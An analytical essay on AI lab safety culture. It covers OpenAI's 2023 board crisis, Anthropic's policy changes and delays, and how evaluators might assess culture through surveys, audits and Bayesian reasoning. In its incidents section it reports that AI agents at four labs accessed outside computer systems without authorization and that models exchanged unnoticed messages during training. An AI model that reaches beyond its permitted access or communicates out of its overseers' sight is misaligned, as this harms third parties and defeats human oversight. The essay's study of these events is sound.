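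| Unauthorized access by AI agents, 2026 | Competition and similar tests | The company developing the model | Four labs had incidents, which came to light differently | Labs that look harder find more |
| Restraint, September to November 2026 | Competition between labs | Public alarm, the odds of regulation, a share sale | OpenAI withheld a model and Anthropic delayed one | Conviction and self-interest favoured the same acts |

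### A board that could not dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that its founders thought this was the most trustworthy structure for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human or greater abilities. In 2017 co-founder Sam Altman explained the choice by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that critics of the company quote in Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER*. When OpenAI later needed investors, it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit, whose board could still dismiss the chief executive.

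OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman throughout, so formal authority can't explain the outcome. A dismissal works only if employees expect one another to keep working under a new leader. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job and changed nothing, but one who left with 700 colleagues for a job at Microsoft would have risked very little. The employees were in a similar position to the engineers in the reporting game, except that the letter showed everyone how many had already signed.

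But employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Loyalty, fear of standing out and the value of the shares all gave people a reason to sign. Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings might separate these motives, but more than 90 percent signed, so there are few non-signers to compare. The board also didn't give safety as its reason for removing Altman, so the episode is better evidence about who controlled OpenAI than about how it treated danger.

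In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI more capable than people, left the company. According to Axios, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that they weighed feedback carefully, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Leike criticized culture and processes together, so his complaint doesn't help separate their effects.

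OpenAI then planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The open letter's signatories objected that this control protected OpenAI's charitable purpose. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general probably helped preserve that power, but the events of 2023 give reason to doubt that directors could use it against the wishes of staff and investors.

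### Former colleagues under the same pressures

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and let a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company choose some of the directors. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for researchers, customers, computer chips and capital. If market structure and incentives alone determined how companies behave, the two should behave much alike.

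Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works through competition for staff, so a rival could copy the practice without sharing the belief behind it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) worries that candidates may cite such practices because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practices' importance.

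In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed actions by Anthropic that he thought were hard to reconcile with its stated caution. They included spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in February 2026. The revision dropped a commitment to slow or stop, regardless of what rivals did, if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

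Amodei replied with a list, which thezvi reproduces, of choices that had cost Anthropic money. The company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise looser ones. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. He defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other items on Calvin's list better.

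The policy revision is more informative than either list because it allows a comparison of Anthropic before and after the change. The founders still ran the company, so Anthropic didn't drop the promise because the people who made it had left. Competition is a more likely reason, which fits the reflection and conditional views. But the founders may also have changed their beliefs about whether a pause by one lab would make anyone safer if less careful labs carried on.

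Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. thezvi describes the two documents as one submission for the law and another "for real". If Anthropic's practice is stricter than its legal commitments, its safety depends more on what its people believe, and outsiders have less to hold it to if those beliefs change.

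Reports about those beliefs are mixed. thezvi finds more understanding and responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other labs, but says that much of the company now assumes it will "muddle through" because it is better run than its rivals. This is one observer's impression, though dilution through rapid hiring could produce the same pattern. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an earlier Axios report that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. If the report is right, it illustrates Van den Steen's point that people who agree have less reason to test their beliefs.

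Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI has the same weakness as the Boeing case. Anthropic's founders chose to leave OpenAI, hired different people and wrote different rules at about the same time, so any difference in the companies' conduct could come from the rules or from the kind of people who joined.

### Similar incidents at four labs

Between July and September 2026, reports emerged that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at four companies had accessed outside computer systems without authorization. The table draws on a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The number of victims in OpenAI's case comes from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

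| Developer | Organizations reached | Became public | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least two | 21 July | Hugging Face, one of the victims, had detected an intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | Three | 30 July | Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | One | 5 August | Meta blamed a misconfigured test by Irregular, an outside firm |
| Google | Three | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal had inquired about the incidents, which took place in May |

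Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that these cases had no significant consequences. But four companies with different founders, owners and stated values had similar failures within months of one another, which suggests a shared cause. All four were competing to build more capable models and testing what those models could do to computer systems.

A contractor could also be a shared cause, since a firm that tests several labs' models can make the same mistake for each of them. Anthropic, like Meta, first stressed misconfiguration. It told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from the letter, according to Calvin's list. A lab's culture would still affect how carefully it checked the contractor's work.

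All four labs had an incident, but they may not have been equally careful. Suppose a careful lab has one incident in every 50,000 test runs, and a careless lab has one in every 10,000. Over 141,000 runs, the careful lab has a 94 percent chance of at least one incident, and the careless lab is almost certain to have one. Both would probably appear on KTVU's list, despite the fivefold difference in their incident rates. To compare the labs, researchers would need to know how many tests each lab ran and how thoroughly it searched the records.

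The labs differed more in how the incidents came to light. Anthropic's staff found theirs by searching old records, whereas OpenAI's became known after a victim noticed an intruder. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's models could also exchange messages during training for months before anyone there noticed. Google's incidents became public about four months after they happened, and only after a newspaper asked about them.

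The order of events could explain much of these differences, even though they seem cultural. By late July Anthropic had OpenAI's experience to learn from, while OpenAI had had no such example. Anthropic knew what to look for, and that concealing an incident could be worse than admitting one. It was also a few months from selling shares to the public, which gives a company legal reasons to find and disclose its problems.

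OpenAI responded by shutting down part of its training system on 20 July and pausing one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company's computing power "moved rather than stopped", so the pause probably set OpenAI back less than a full halt would have. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them gained unauthorized internet access.

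Google seems to have sped up its model releases. *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report from November in which the head of Google DeepMind attributed the faster pace partly to AI's growing role in its own development. Google may care less about the danger, but it may also have faced less public pressure to slow down because OpenAI's incident drew attention first.

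### Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its rules for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that "we need to talk about culture" as well as rules and laws.

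Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

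Robinson's evidence covers more than culture. OpenAI's optimism about fixing problems as they appear is a shared belief. But he wrote that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues had experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down, which is a matter of hiring. The rush from one launch to the next may reflect competition. He also called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry", according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. If he is right, a fault peculiar to OpenAI's culture can't fully explain them.

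An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. People Matters adds that OpenAI said it was still strengthening its safety practices. On 28 September, the company had halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. At Boeing, by contrast, colleagues had dismissed the engineers' questions about MCAS. However, OpenAI had just been through two months of public alarm, and the same objections from its researchers might have failed a year earlier.

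Current and former OpenAI employees disagreed about how far Robinson was right, in responses collected by thezvi. Joshua Achiam, a current employee, called the central criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former employee, regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment, because it had ended up "giving license to sloppiness". An employee who posts as roon called the approach a "massive success" and argued that it was how OpenAI would learn whether further progress was too dangerous.

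According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and pressed for change but found this next to impossible at OpenAI's pace. His essay is valuable because he saw the launches from the inside, but it can't show whether a different culture would have survived the same launch schedule.

Resignations are a poor way to compare labs. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic a month before Robinson left. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he said of the two labs that "neither company is acting responsibly". A lab that hires people who worry about AI will employ more people willing to resign over it, so a careful lab could lose more staff in protest than a careless one.

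OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time as Robinson's resignation, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. This is according to Bot Mutiny, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting and notes that TechCrunch reported no link to Robinson. thezvi, a critic of OpenAI's safety record, writes that the company felt forced to dismiss them. Judging the company's allegation would require the researchers' own account and details of what the information was and who received it. Almost any employer would have dismissed them if they leaked trade secrets, but the case would look more like retaliation if they were trying to warn someone of a danger.

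In either case, the dismissals could make others less willing to speak up. Colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that objecting alone is riskier than they had thought. In the reporting game, this corresponds to a lower payoff g for a lone objector.

### What restraint cost, and why the labs accepted it

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each called for limits on AI development. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions, and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He added that no incident had prompted the delay: "We undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted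 in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a consequence of the company's "core belief" that AI should empower people. Altman conceded on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In a commentary on the statement, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*,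 Downes (2026) calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". OpenAI indeed gives up little under the proposal until someone sets a threshold, whereas it gave up a product by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's delay set it back considerably if its account is accurate. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in 2026 loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. Anthropic also moved dozens of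 technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. The best evidence that the delay happened is the document Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. In it, the company said it had recently decided to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

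The filing also makes Anthropic's motive harder to judge. Weights are among the company's most valuable property, so protecting them from thieves serves its owners as well as the public. In the filing, Anthropic listed the delay among risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company trying to raise its share price would have little reason to present the delay this way, though the law may have required Anthropic to do so.

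Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence about whether caution benefits a company financially. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches, and it was also recovering from a fall the week before.

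The prospect of regulation gave both labs another reason to speak, since a company that expects a law would rather help write it. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely. Amodei's proposal would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, while Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days. Such a law would reduce the competitive disadvantage of Anthropic's caution by requiring its competitors to wait too.

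Reputation may be the hardest motive to separate from conviction, because Amodei argues that responsible practices attract talent and customers. If he is right, the delay is partly an investment in the company's reputation. He had also argued in September that AI companies should compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We have tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit."

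Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from general release is better evidence of conviction than the November delay. Anthropic began withholding Mythos well before the incidents and the midterms, and did so for about four months, compared with six weeks for the November delay. But it gave selected partners early access for cyberdefence, and may have gained goodwill from them.

Anthropic's two decisions in 2026 also resemble repealing a seat-belt fine to see whether drivers still buckle up. In February the company dropped its promise to stop if it couldn't manage the risks, and in November it delayed a model although no rule required it to. This suggests that its caution didn't depend entirely on the promise. But its incentives had also changed by then. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent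 commitments.

How much conviction can achieve depends on the kind of game the labs are playing. Axios compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. If so, expecting rivals to be careful won't make a lab careful, and someone has to change the payoffs. OpenAI's statement describes something closer to the reporting game. The company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Knowing this would affect its own caution only if it were willing to hold back when others did. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company as wanting standards that don't put more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

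Neither lab's leaders claim that a good culture would be enough. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that thezvi quotes. This is close to the conditional view, even though Amodei has an unusually strong interest in saying that people can rely on his company's convictions.

Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be more persuasive than the original delay if a rival had released a stronger model by then. But only Anthropic knows what would satisfy it, which is the problem of clarity that Gibbons and Henderson describe. Evaluators working inside the company could tell outsiders whether Anthropic had kept its promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let such evaluators in, although thezvi reports that neither lab has given them all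 the access it promised.

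## How to use evidence about culture when assessing an AI lab

On the reflection view, an evaluator with limited time inside an AI lab should look at incentives and decision rights and ignore culture, with one exception. The evaluator should find out who can stop a release, who appoints and pays the head of safety, and whether bonuses depend on launch dates. The exception is that if culture mirrors structure, it can reveal parts of the structure that nobody wrote down. For example, if no contract mentions launch dates but staff throughout the lab expect to lose out on promotion for delaying a launch, their expectation is evidence about how the lab promotes people in practice.

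If culture affects safety independently of incentives and structure, it is evidence in its own right. Two labs with identical contracts and rules could deserve different ratings because people at only one of them expect colleagues to back an objection.

On the conditional view, the evaluator first asks whether the lab's structure allows culture to affect safety. Careful staff may make very little difference if the chief executive can release a model over everyone's objections and has a strong financial reason to do so. Careless staff may also make little difference if a regulator tests every model itself and can block a release. Culture's influence can also vary within a lab. Engineers might have no say over the release date but complete discretion over how closely they read the test logs. The evaluator should write down where culture could matter before looking at any evidence about it.

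### What current assessments examine

The European Union's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI already asks labs about their culture. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

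That chapter commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators. The one closest to culture in the narrow sense is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Because the indicators are only examples, signatories don't have to run the survey. Most of the others concern structure, incentives or conduct, such as whether the company gives its risk staff enough independence, acts on internal reports, and doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes risk culture as something beyond formal structures, but one of its examples is regularly telling employees about the whistleblower policy, which is a formal procedure. This mix of indicators suits a regulator who wants several ways to catch a careless lab, but it doesn't show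 whether culture adds anything to structure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest overall score was Anthropic's 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or lower. NVIDIA scored 75 percent for promising safety drills and risk-aware practices in daily work. Anthropic scored 50 percent for mandatory training in information security, and xAI scored 50 percent for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. None of these statements shows what employees think would happen to a colleague who objected to a launch.

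The scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company may write little down while a careless one promises a lot. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Companies behind the frontier may also find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ranking also depends on whether one rates documents or wider practice. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also counts other safety practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

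Meta's whistleblowing policy is an example of the gap between written policy and practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the policy reasonable marks for quality but finds that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Auditors with access to a company could compare its documents with its conduct. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine the whole company, including informal problems such as "a culture of corner-cutting" that come up in staff interviews. They note that outside assessments of AI rarely cover safety culture. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, has founded an institute to promote such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).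 The paper's four proposed levels of audit differ in how much auditors could learn about culture.

| Level of assurance | Length | Access that bears on culture | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 |
| Moderate | Months | Interviews across departments; records of decisions and of concerns that staff passed upwards | $1 million or more |
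| High | Several years | Interviews with any relevant employee; internal messages about safety; a safety culture assessment across departments | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Interviews at short notice; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

Only the third level includes a dedicated culture assessment. Brundage and colleagues thought that level might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. At the second level, auditors have to assume that the parts of the company they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor may also avoid auditors who ask awkward questions about managers. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find other ways of paying auditors before it grows much further.

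### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | How a lab could game it | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Ask vague questions, or ask them just after good news | Control of the questions and timing; anonymous answers by team and rank |
| Interviews | Choose or coach the people who take part | A full staff list, private meetings and a waiver of non-disparagement terms |
| Handling of internal objections | Keep serious objections out of writing | Records of objections and decisions, to compare with what staff remember |
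| Near-miss reports | Report many trivial events and few serious ones | Raw logs from which to draw a random sample |
| Departures | Pay people who leave to keep quiet | A list of leavers, their contracts and a chance to talk to them |
| Decisions that cost money | Present a delay with another cause as caution | Plans and forecasts that the lab wrote before the decision |

A survey is the cheapest of these methods and the only one that can reach everyone. But employees who own shares have a reason to make their lab look good, even if no manager pressures them. Averages can also hide differences within a lab. At American nuclear plants, survey answers varied more within sites than between them, so an evaluator should compare teams within a lab before comparing labs. The best questions are about what colleagues would do in a particular situation, since almost everyone will agree that safety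 matters.

Interviews allow follow-up questions. An evaluator can ask when somebody last objected to a release and what happened next, then check the answer against the records and the objector's own account. Interviews work poorly if the lab picks the interviewees, because the people with the most to say may be on a team the evaluator never meets or may have left the lab.

An evaluator can learn more from how an organization handles objections than from how many are raised. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond portfolio. The department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. An evaluator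 who checked only that the bank had a risk department and ran stress tests would have passed it. Reading what the department did with the result would have alarmed the evaluator, although nobody knows how many banks have adjusted their models in the same way and survived.

A high count of reported near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not, can mean either that a lab has many of them or that its staff report most of them. Suppose one lab has 40 near misses in a year and its staff report 80 percent of them, while another has 100 and its staff report 20 percent. The safer lab would have more reports, 32 against 20. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the share that staff report, for example by searching a random sample of test runs for near misses that nobody reported. The EU code does little to help, because it asks for data on near misses mainly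 when they seem connected to a serious incident.

Resignations are also hard to interpret because they can have different causes. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose among employers and do move when they think a firm is not serious about safety. A wave of resignations might therefore be a warning, but rivals may also have offered more money. Comparing resignation rates for safety staff and other researchers at the same lab helps distinguish these explanations, since higher pay offers across the field should draw people from both groups. A lab could make this comparison misleading by moving its critics to other teams before they resign.

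A decision that costs a lab money is harder to fake than a good answer on a questionnaire. But such decisions are rare, and the lab chooses which ones to publicize. An evaluator also needs to know about times when the lab considered a delay and decided against it, so internal plans are more useful here than announcements.

### How much a piece of evidence should change an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence should move an evaluator. Call a lab robust if its people would act on a serious safety concern even when this was expensive, and fragile if they would find reasons not to. Suppose the evaluator begins by thinking the two equally likely. If a proportion a of robust labs and a proportion b of fragile labs would produce a certain piece of evidence, then after seeing it the probability that the lab is robust is

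a / (a + b).

The percentages in the first two columns below are invented.

| Evidence | Robust labs that would show it | Fragile labs that would show it | Probability of robustness if the evaluator sees it | If the evaluator looks and doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good survey | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly delay | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Delay that also serves the lab's interests | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

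Nearly all robust labs and most fragile ones get good survey results, so a good result hardly changes the evaluator's opinion. A bad result is much more informative because robust labs rarely get one. Surveys are therefore better for finding labs to worry about than for clearing them.

The costly delay is stronger evidence because a fragile lab is only half as likely as the other kind to accept one. It is weaker evidence if the delay also protects trade secrets or reassures a regulator, because a fragile lab then has reasons to wait that are unrelated to safety. In the last row, both kinds of lab delay more often, but the increase is much larger among fragile labs, so the delay becomes nearly as uninformative as the survey. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model raised this difficulty. The evaluator should ask what a lab with no interest in safety would have done in the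 same position.

About six good surveys would provide as much evidence as one costly delay, but only if each survey gave independent information, which six surveys of the same employees by the same managers don't. The conclusion also depends on the evaluator's initial estimate. An evaluator who first put the chance of robustness at 20 percent would raise it to only 33 percent after a costly delay.

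On the conditional view, an evaluator can come to think better of a lab's culture without expecting many fewer accidents. Suppose where staff can stop a release, a lab with a robust culture has a 2 percent chance of a serious incident each year and a lab with a fragile one has a 10 percent chance. If the evaluator's probability that the culture is robust rises from 50 to 67 percent, the expected risk falls from 6 to 4.7 percent. Now suppose executives routinely overrule staff, and the chances are 9 percent with a robust culture and 10 percent with a fragile one. The same change of opinion lowers the expected risk only from 9.5 to 9.3 percent, and the evaluator would have done better to investigate who can overrule whom.

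### Can a lab install a safety culture?

Once evaluators reward certain signs of culture, labs will want to produce them. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as a component that a company can add to a system, like a filter on a model's output. They also argue that a good AUC, a common score for a model's performance, is weak evidence that the whole system is safe. They write that "culture is not an operating system". Culture may make it acceptable for a junior engineer to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organization has chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

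A lab might, for example, appoint an official critic for every launch. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality. They add that a critic who lacks independence, information, protection or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. Documentation can also become a formality, and a lot of irrelevant paperwork may hide a risk more effectively than saying nothing.

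Kroll and colleagues prefer commitments that specify in advance what happens when someone objects. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep online services running. Engineers and managers agree on how much a service can fail, and they hold back new features if it exceeds that limit. Leaders can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. An AI lab could similarly agree to postpone a release if more than a certain number of test results remained unexplained. Kroll and colleagues recognize that the comparison is limited, because a company loses its own customers when its service fails and so wants the rule to work. Where the harm would fall on outsiders, they think regulation or other outside pressure may have to supply the motive.

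*Unsafe at any AUC* shows why willing staff need authority, but rules also depend on staff being willing to follow them. *Safety culture for AI is important*, an Effective Altruism Forum post introducing a paper on the subject, argues that "most safety measures turn into box-ticking" if people don't care about safety. Its examples are fraudulent companies that went through audits and carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. It adds that audits and standards can help people who do care. The examples show that people can game rules, but the cheats also had a financial motive, so they don't show that a better culture would have stopped the cheating.

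An evaluator can look for two kinds of case in a lab's past. The first is a launch that a written rule required the lab to delay, which shows whether the lab followed the rule when doing so was expensive. The second is a danger that no rule covered. If someone noticed it, objected without any duty to do so and got a serious hearing, compliance procedures don't explain the response. A lab that did well only in the first kind of case may cope badly with a new kind of model, and one that did well only in the second may depend on a few people who could leave.

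### When an assessment expires

Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving features such as safety culture once or twice a year. They also want certificates to lose their standing automatically when something important changes, but acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed which changes should count. In the case of culture, strong candidates are rapid growth, new leadership and a share sale.

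If a lab doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, 29 percent of its employees six months after a survey will have joined since the survey. The survey doesn't measure what these newcomers believe, and it may not describe the veterans either if they doubt that the newcomers would back them.

A new chief executive can immediately make an assessment of a lab's culture out of date, even if the written rules stay the same. Staff base their expectations about how objections will be received on how the previous chief executive responded to them, and they have no such experience with the successor. A new head of safety, or a new manager between that person and the chief executive, can have a similar but smaller effect.

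A share sale changes incentives in more than one direction. Before the sale, employees may keep quiet to avoid spoiling it. Once they can sell their shares, they have less to lose by objecting or resigning, but the most experienced people can also afford to leave. The company also gains new owners and new duties to disclose risks. Evidence about culture from before the sale therefore came from people in a different position, though an evaluator can't assume that the culture will get worse.

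Documents expire too. Stelling and colleagues scored the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from May 2025, which the company replaced the following February.

Old evidence still has some value. Suppose a costly delay had raised the probability of robustness to 67 percent, and the lab then changed its chief executive. If the evaluator sees a 30 percent chance that this change made the earlier evidence worthless, returning the probability to 50 percent, the overall probability falls to 62 percent. To check quickly whether it should fall further, the evaluator could ask recent recruits and long-serving staff separately what would happen to a colleague who tried to stop a launch.
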